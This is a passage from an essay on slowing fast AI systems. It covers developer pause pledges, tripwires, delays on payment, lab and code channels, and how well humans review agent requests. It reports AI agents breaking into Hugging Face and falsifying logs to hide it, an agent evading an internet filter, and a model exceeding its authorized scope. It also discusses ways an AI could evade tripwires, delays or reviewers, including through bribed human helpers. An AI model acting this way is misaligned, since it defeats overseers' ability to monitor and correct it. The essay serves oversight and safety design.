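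OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" level for models so dangerous that they need safeguards even during development. The 2025 version allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI had to say so publicly first. In August and September 2026 OpenAI held back several pieces of work, according to its post *Path to Astra* and reports by Axios, Reuters and the Press Trust of India.

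| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Internal work on its GPT-6 Astra model that didn't meet stricter controls | OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level |
| August 18 (announced) | Some training of its latest models for release, for two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| By September 25 | All other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent evaded an internet filter on September 20 |
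| September 28 (reported) | The October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope |

The Associated Press instead linked the late September pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

These pauses show that a developer will sometimes stop valuable work without a law forcing it to. Anthropic did so even after dropping its pledge, saying in August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks. But most of these pauses came after something had gone wrong, when a company has its reputation and possible lawsuits to worry about. A pledge is supposed to make a company stop before anything goes wrong. The best example of stopping early is the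 shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, although that stopped the model's release and not its development.

OpenAI's one preset threshold had a less dramatic effect. On September 1 the company declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and two days later it began releasing the model, limiting the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Supporters can say the threshold worked, because it was meant to require safeguards and OpenAI added them. Critics can reply that OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged the safeguards and profited from the release.

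A company's own policy is a weak pre-commitment, because the company can withdraw it by publishing a new one. It pays a price in embarrassment, which ties its hands only mildly. That price stays about the same while the cost of pausing grows as rivals catch up and customers wait, so the company has the most reason to rewrite the promise just when it is about to matter. (A rewrite can also make the rules stricter.)

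A promise to pause if competitors also pause would answer the objection about stopping alone, but the companies would need a way to check on each other. A large data center is hard to hide, but an outsider can't easily tell whether its computers are training a new model or serving customers. A legal requirement would be harder to rewrite than a company policy, though it would bind only developers within its jurisdiction.

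### Bostrom's tripwires

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "tripwire" in yet another sense, to mean a mechanism that tests an AI system, possibly without its knowledge, and shuts it down if it detects signs of danger. For example, a developer might install a fake internet connection that cuts the power if the system tries to use it. This kind of tripwire can work without anyone getting hurt, and it doesn't depend on a government's or a company's willingness to respond.

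The decision to shut the system down is made in advance, but people still have to decide whether to switch it back on. A developer in a hurry may conclude that the alarm was false, restart the system and loosen the test.

Bostrom thought tripwires could give some protection during development, but he doubted they could contain a full superintelligence, which might find a way around any test people could devise. Much less capable systems can already interfere with some kinds of monitoring. According to VOA, the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. A tripwire that relied on those logs might have missed the break-in, so tripwires should use records the system can't change, such as those from separate equipment that monitors its network traffic.

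## Could people slow the channels through which a fast AI acts?

A developer's tripwire protects other people only if the developer installs it and takes it seriously. Banks, software registries, laboratories, factories and courts might be able to protect themselves without the developer's help. Thinking a thousand times faster than a person doesn't by itself let an AI pay anyone, install code on other people's computers, get an experimental result, build a machine or win a lawsuit. To do these things, it has to use a *channel*, any route by which a decision takes effect in the world, and people run most channels.

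If people made the important channels slow enough to inspect, they would only have to judge the AI's requests, and could refuse them. They wouldn't have to think as fast as the AI, understand its reasoning or trust the company that built it.

### Proposals to slow AI down

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, comes closest to proposing this. They think large numbers of AI agents may come to trade with each other and divide up work. They want to keep this market apart from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure, with only a few monitored connections. A person would check an agent's code, payments or messages before they took effect outside. If agents suddenly made far more transactions, or one group took an unusual share of resources, a circuit breaker would raise their costs or limit how often they could make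 requests. In the worst case, it would pause all nonessential activity.

Tomašev and his co-authors argue that visible transactions may be easier to govern than an AI's hidden reasoning. But they admit that the market is worth having only if agents can affect the outside world, and that a capable system might send more requests than people can check. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues that people need to set up safeguards in advance, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant.

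Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare training an AI to behave well with training drivers, and point out that roads also have traffic lights, speed limits and emergency lanes. They suggest that services such as payment systems could have a separate entrance for AI agents. If a malicious program started spreading among agents, the service could close that entrance and keep serving people. A service could also look for users who act faster than people can and limit their access.

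Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes slowing the AI's thinking instead. In *d/acc* (2025), he suggests building the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years, in case AI begins to look catastrophically dangerous. For example, industrial AI chips could stop working unless three international bodies all signed a new authorization every week. The same signatures would cover every chip, so nobody could exempt a favored country or army. He would rely on legal liability first and turn to this plan only if liability weren't enough.

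Vitalik Buterin wants the ability to slow AI later, rather than a slowdown now. He made this argument against a moratorium on data centers in December 2025, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*. New York has since adopted a one-year moratorium on building data centers that use 50 megawatts or more, according to Ars Technica's *New York bans data center construction for a year, rattling AI industry* (2026). That may limit future computing power, but it doesn't delay anything an existing AI does.

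All these measures would give people more time, which is valuable only if they use it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that AI could force societies to settle major questions much faster than their institutions can. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model, gives two reasons to expand a risky technology slowly. People can learn whether it is harmful, and they can work on reducing the harm while it is still small enough to manage.

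### How a one-day delay affects a fast thinker

Suppose an AI's plan needs 100 successive results from a laboratory, each of which determines what to ask for next. If the laboratory holds every request for a day, the plan takes at least 100 days, however fast the AI thinks. In general, the plan takes

$$T = N\left(d + \frac{h}{s}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of successive results, $d$ is the delay on each, $h$ is how long a person would have to think about each one, and $s$ is how many times faster than a person the planner thinks. If a person would need ten days of thought per result, and the laboratory otherwise took no time at all, the totals would be:

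| Thinking speed | Without the delay | With a one-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a person | 1,000 days | 1,100 days |
| 10 times faster | 100 days | 200 days |
| 1,000 times faster | 1 day | 101 days |
| Unlimited | No time | 100 days |

The delay makes the person 10 percent slower and the 1,000-times-faster AI about 100 times slower. The AI still finishes first, but its lead shrinks from a factor of 1,000 to 11. The delay removes most of the AI's advantage because the plan has so many waits, whereas an equal delay on a stock exchange doesn't change who wins a race for a stale quote.

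This works only if the results have to come one after another. If the 100 requests don't depend on each other, the AI can send them all on Monday and have every result on Tuesday.

The wait also gives the AI time to think. During a one-day delay, an AI that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person gets the equivalent of 1,000 days of human thought, or about 2.7 years, while a reviewer gets at most one working day. The delay therefore doesn't help people out-think the AI, which may use the time to choose its next request better.

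The reviewer only has to decide whether to allow one request, which is easier than devising a better plan than the AI's. A delay is most useful when she can decide by checking something fairly simple, such as whether the company named on an order exists and really placed it.

Buterin's proposal would reduce the AI's thinking itself. If losing 90 to 99 percent of its computing power slowed the AI in proportion, it would do only 10 to 100 days of thinking in a day, not 1,000. But an operator might instead run fewer copies of the AI at full speed, and each copy would still do 1,000.

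### Why a delay needs a cap

Suppose 5,000 requests arrive each day, and the laboratory has 20 reviewers who can each check ten. They check 200 requests, or 4 percent, and the other 4,800 go through unread when the day is over. As with the bank's backlog of suspicious payments, a longer wait wouldn't help.

To check everything, the laboratory would need 480 more reviewers or a cap of 200 requests a day. Under that cap, the requests it now receives in one day would take 25 days, and most of the people waiting would be honest customers. A small charge for each request, which Tomašev and colleagues consider for dealings between agents, might discourage the least useful requests. A cap per customer would be fairer, but an AI could get around it by posing as many customers. The laboratory would therefore need to know which person or company was behind each request, and Chan and colleagues propose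 ways to link agents to legal identities.

They also mention that a trusted automated system could check requests when there are too many for people to check. But people would then be relying on another AI's judgment.

### How well people check an AI's requests

Reviewers also miss dangerous commands. The largest test involved Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent that writes software and can ask its user before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how a research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work with the agent in a test environment. Once in each session, the researchers replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests.

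The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people guarding a real company's data might be more careful. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing these requests with its own automated check. But its figures from ordinary use suggest a similar habit, with users approving 97 percent of requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness.

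In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who weren't programmers supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who approved actions one at a time let through about 40 percent of the unwanted ones.

Another group could set rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each kind, they could tell the agent to go ahead, to ask first or never to do it. They mostly left the decision for later, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They let through about 60 percent of the unwanted actions, and had personally approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead.

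Fatigue probably doesn't explain this difference, because people in the group with rules saw only about 11 requests each, compared with 18 for the others. Writing the rules may have made them feel safer, but the two arrangements differed in several ways, so the study doesn't establish the cause.

Fatigue does seem to matter when people review more requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, which some users do because they would otherwise face hundreds of requests in a session. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical systems, one that asks its reviewer about five actions a day and one that asks about 500. The second may be less safe than it sounds, because by the 300th request the reviewer may be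 approving everything.

These error rates make a large difference to the laboratory. Suppose a plan includes ten clearly dangerous requests, and the chance of catching each one is independent of the others:

| Requests checked | Dangerous requests a reviewer catches | Chance of stopping at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 13.6% | 5% |
| All | 5% (tired) | 40% |
| All | 13.6% | 77% |
| All | 17% (fresh) | 84% |

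A cap therefore lets reviewers see every request and gives them fewer to read. The real chances of catching a harmful request are probably lower, since a reviewer who misunderstands one request is likely to misunderstand the next. Catching one also helps much more if the laboratory then stops the customer's other orders.

Reviewers can probably do better than this. Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented but only 3 percent of its individual requests. People evidently give a whole plan more attention, though some of those plans were probably poor ideas. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites studies in which deliberate delays helped people tell good AI advice from bad, so making reviewers wait before they can approve anything may help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see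 whether reviewers notice, rotating people between tasks, and not letting anyone who benefits from a request approve it.

Experience may also help people oversee agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching for trouble instead of reading every request, but this works only if they can step in before an action takes effect.

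### Plans with fewer steps

The calculation assumes that the AI needs 100 results, but a better planner might need far fewer. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* makes this argument on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. They concede that minds thinking a thousand times faster than ours would still have to wait for some experiments, but argue that a good enough thinker can often get the answer from existing data, find a faster test or run many tests at once.

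They compare software with space probes. Programmers try things constantly because a mistake does little harm, while engineers who can launch only one probe think much harder beforehand and pack it with instruments. A delay would push an AI to plan more like the probe engineers. If its plan then needed only five results instead of 100, the one-day delay on each would hold it up for only five days.

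Running tests at the same time takes many more requests, however. Suppose each experiment has ten possible results. To avoid waiting for the first result, the AI could order ten versions of the second experiment, one for each possible result of the first, and 100 versions of the third. Three steps would then take one day but need 111 requests instead of three, and a fourth step would bring the total to 1,111. Even if the AI could use the laboratory's whole cap of 200 requests a day, it could combine only three steps at a time, so the 100-step plan would take at least 34 days. With ten requests a day, it couldn't combine even two steps. An AI that could predict the likely results would need fewer versions, but a cap would still make the delay much harder to avoid.

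Nobody knows how many steps a dangerous plan would need. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) notes that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but have rarely estimated how long a given AI would take to develop a particular technology. Without such estimates, people can't know whether a one-day delay at each step would set an AI back five days or five years. Reviewers would also have fewer chances to notice a plan with fewer steps.

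### Undelayed routes and human helpers

An AI delayed at one laboratory can try another, just as fast traders can move to an exchange without a delay. It might also get a person to act for it. *Contra EY*, an essay on whether an AI could destroy humanity without trial and error, quotes a scenario by Yudkowsky in which an AI orders biological materials online. The AI persuades or bribes someone to work with them, and that person doesn't know an AI is behind the request.

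A delay that applied only to AI systems would miss this helper. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to separate agents' traffic from other software's, let alone from that of a person following an AI's instructions. The solution is to delay orders by type, regardless of who places them. The helper would then have to wait like any other customer, and the laboratory wouldn't need to work out whether an AI was involved.

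Slowing these channels doesn't stop an AI from persuading someone to help it during an ordinary conversation, since nobody can delay every conversation by a day. But if that person then tries to transfer money or order equipment, the delay still applies.

### Requests that look harmless

A reviewer may read a request carefully and still not learn what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a short command that runs a setup program. The command looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever code the program contains. Uninformative requests like this were a factor in 31 of the reports. Similarly, a laboratory order may be dangerous only when combined with another order sent to a different company.

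More time helps a reviewer only if she can see the effects of a request, such as which files it will delete or who will receive the money. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who work in software, recommends making consequences clearer and showing whether they are reversible. Companies would have to compare their records to notice a combination of orders, and a one-day wait would at least give them time to do so.

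The hardest objection to answer is probably that some requests will look harmless even to reviewers who have full information about them, because the danger depends on knowledge that only the AI has. Reviewers would approve all of these requests, though a cap would limit how many get through in a day.

### Rivals who decline to slow down

Tomašev and colleagues warn that safety checks could make careful agents slower and more expensive, so customers would choose careless ones. They suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, though they admit that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

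Placing the delay in the channel avoids much of this problem. If a bank holds every large payment for a day, a developer gains nothing on those payments by building a less patient agent. This is the main advantage of a channel delay over a promise by AI companies to pause their own work, which restricts only the companies that keep it.

Those who run the channels then face the competitive pressure. A bank or laboratory that makes customers wait may lose them to one that doesn't, and a country may attract business by not requiring delays. Buterin thinks attempts to hold technology back can't work forever, because whoever cheats most gets ahead. A delay will last longest where a few companies control the channel, or where customers can't easily take their business abroad.

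### Defenders and emergencies

People will also use AI to detect attacks, repair software and develop medicines, and a delay on everyone would slow that work too. The rules can instead delay new actions but let defenders cancel them at once, as with IEX's repricing. If payments had to wait a day, a bank's own AI could still freeze a suspicious one in a second. Tomašev and colleagues would let some automated systems stop other agents at superhuman speed, with a safe way to resume after a false alarm.

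However, besides canceling things, defenders need to take new actions, such as installing security fixes and ordering laboratory tests. A cut in computing power would be worse for them, because it would slow the AI they were using for research during the years they had gained to prepare.

In an emergency, people could die while a request waits a day. The emergency lanes in Chan and his co-authors' comparison with traffic suggest letting urgent requests go first once a person has checked them. If 1 percent of the laboratory's 5,000 requests were urgent, five of its 20 reviewers could check all 50 in a day. But once customers learned that urgent requests didn't have to wait, more of them would call theirs urgent. If 10 percent did, there would be 500, far more than all 20 reviewers could check in a day. The laboratory would have to penalize false claims, for example by suspending the customers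 who made them.

### Conditions for each channel

In every channel, the delay has to give people enough time to notice a problem and respond. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 attack three days after it ended, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. A one-day delay may be long enough to judge a request but too short to find out who is behind it, so institutions would need to establish that beforehand.

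Delays would work best on large payments to new recipients, combined with a limit on how many smaller payments the same owner could send. Banks can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment, so they could let reversible payments through quickly and correct mistakes later. Chan and colleagues caution that users may supervise their agents less carefully if they expect someone to undo the damage. The delay would fail if the money could leave through a bank or cryptocurrency system that didn't delay payments and couldn't reverse them.

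Registries can hold new code releases while people and scanners inspect them, as long as genuine security fixes can go out sooner. The delay protects other people's computers, but it doesn't affect code that an AI writes and runs on machines it already controls.

Delaying laboratory orders is more promising. Orders already take time to fill and deliver, so another day would matter little to most customers, while nobody can undo the physical harm from a dangerous product. The delay would need to cover nearly all suppliers, who would have to share enough information to recognize orders that are dangerous in combination. It would do little against an AI that needed only one or two orders.

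Building machinery is slow at present because people have to mine the materials, approve the plans and do much of the work. Nautilus' *A reality check on superhuman AI* makes this argument against predictions of sudden robot factories. The protection this delay provides could disappear if robots did the work. Epoch AI cites an analysis by Damon Binder in which an economy with abundant robot labor could double its solar power system in weeks.

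Delaying each doubling greatly slows exponential growth. Suppose the number of robot factories doubles every three weeks, starting from one. After 51 weeks there would be about 131,000. If each doubling also had to wait four weeks for a permit, there would be only 128 after 49 weeks. But people would have to require the permits while they still controlled the land, materials and power supply.

Courts and government offices are already slow, so an AI that files lawsuits or applications gains little from quick reactions. It could still file thousands, and a court would need fees or limits to keep up. Legal challenges may also delay efforts to slow AI. A developer has challenged a data center moratorium in Imperial County, California, arguing that an emergency measure requires a "current and immediate threat", according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*.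 In July 2026 the court pressed the county to say what irreparable harm justified the freeze. A government that waits for an emergency before seeking the power to impose delays might still be in court over that power during the emergency.

Buterin's cut in computing power would require manufacturers to build the controls into their chips years before anyone needed them, and governments would have to find the chips that lacked them. The three bodies would also have to agree to stop signing. If they agreed the day after a renewal, the chips would run for another six days. Buterin calls the idea a temporary stopgap, because he expects that within about five years a laptop will be able to do what only a supercomputer can do today.
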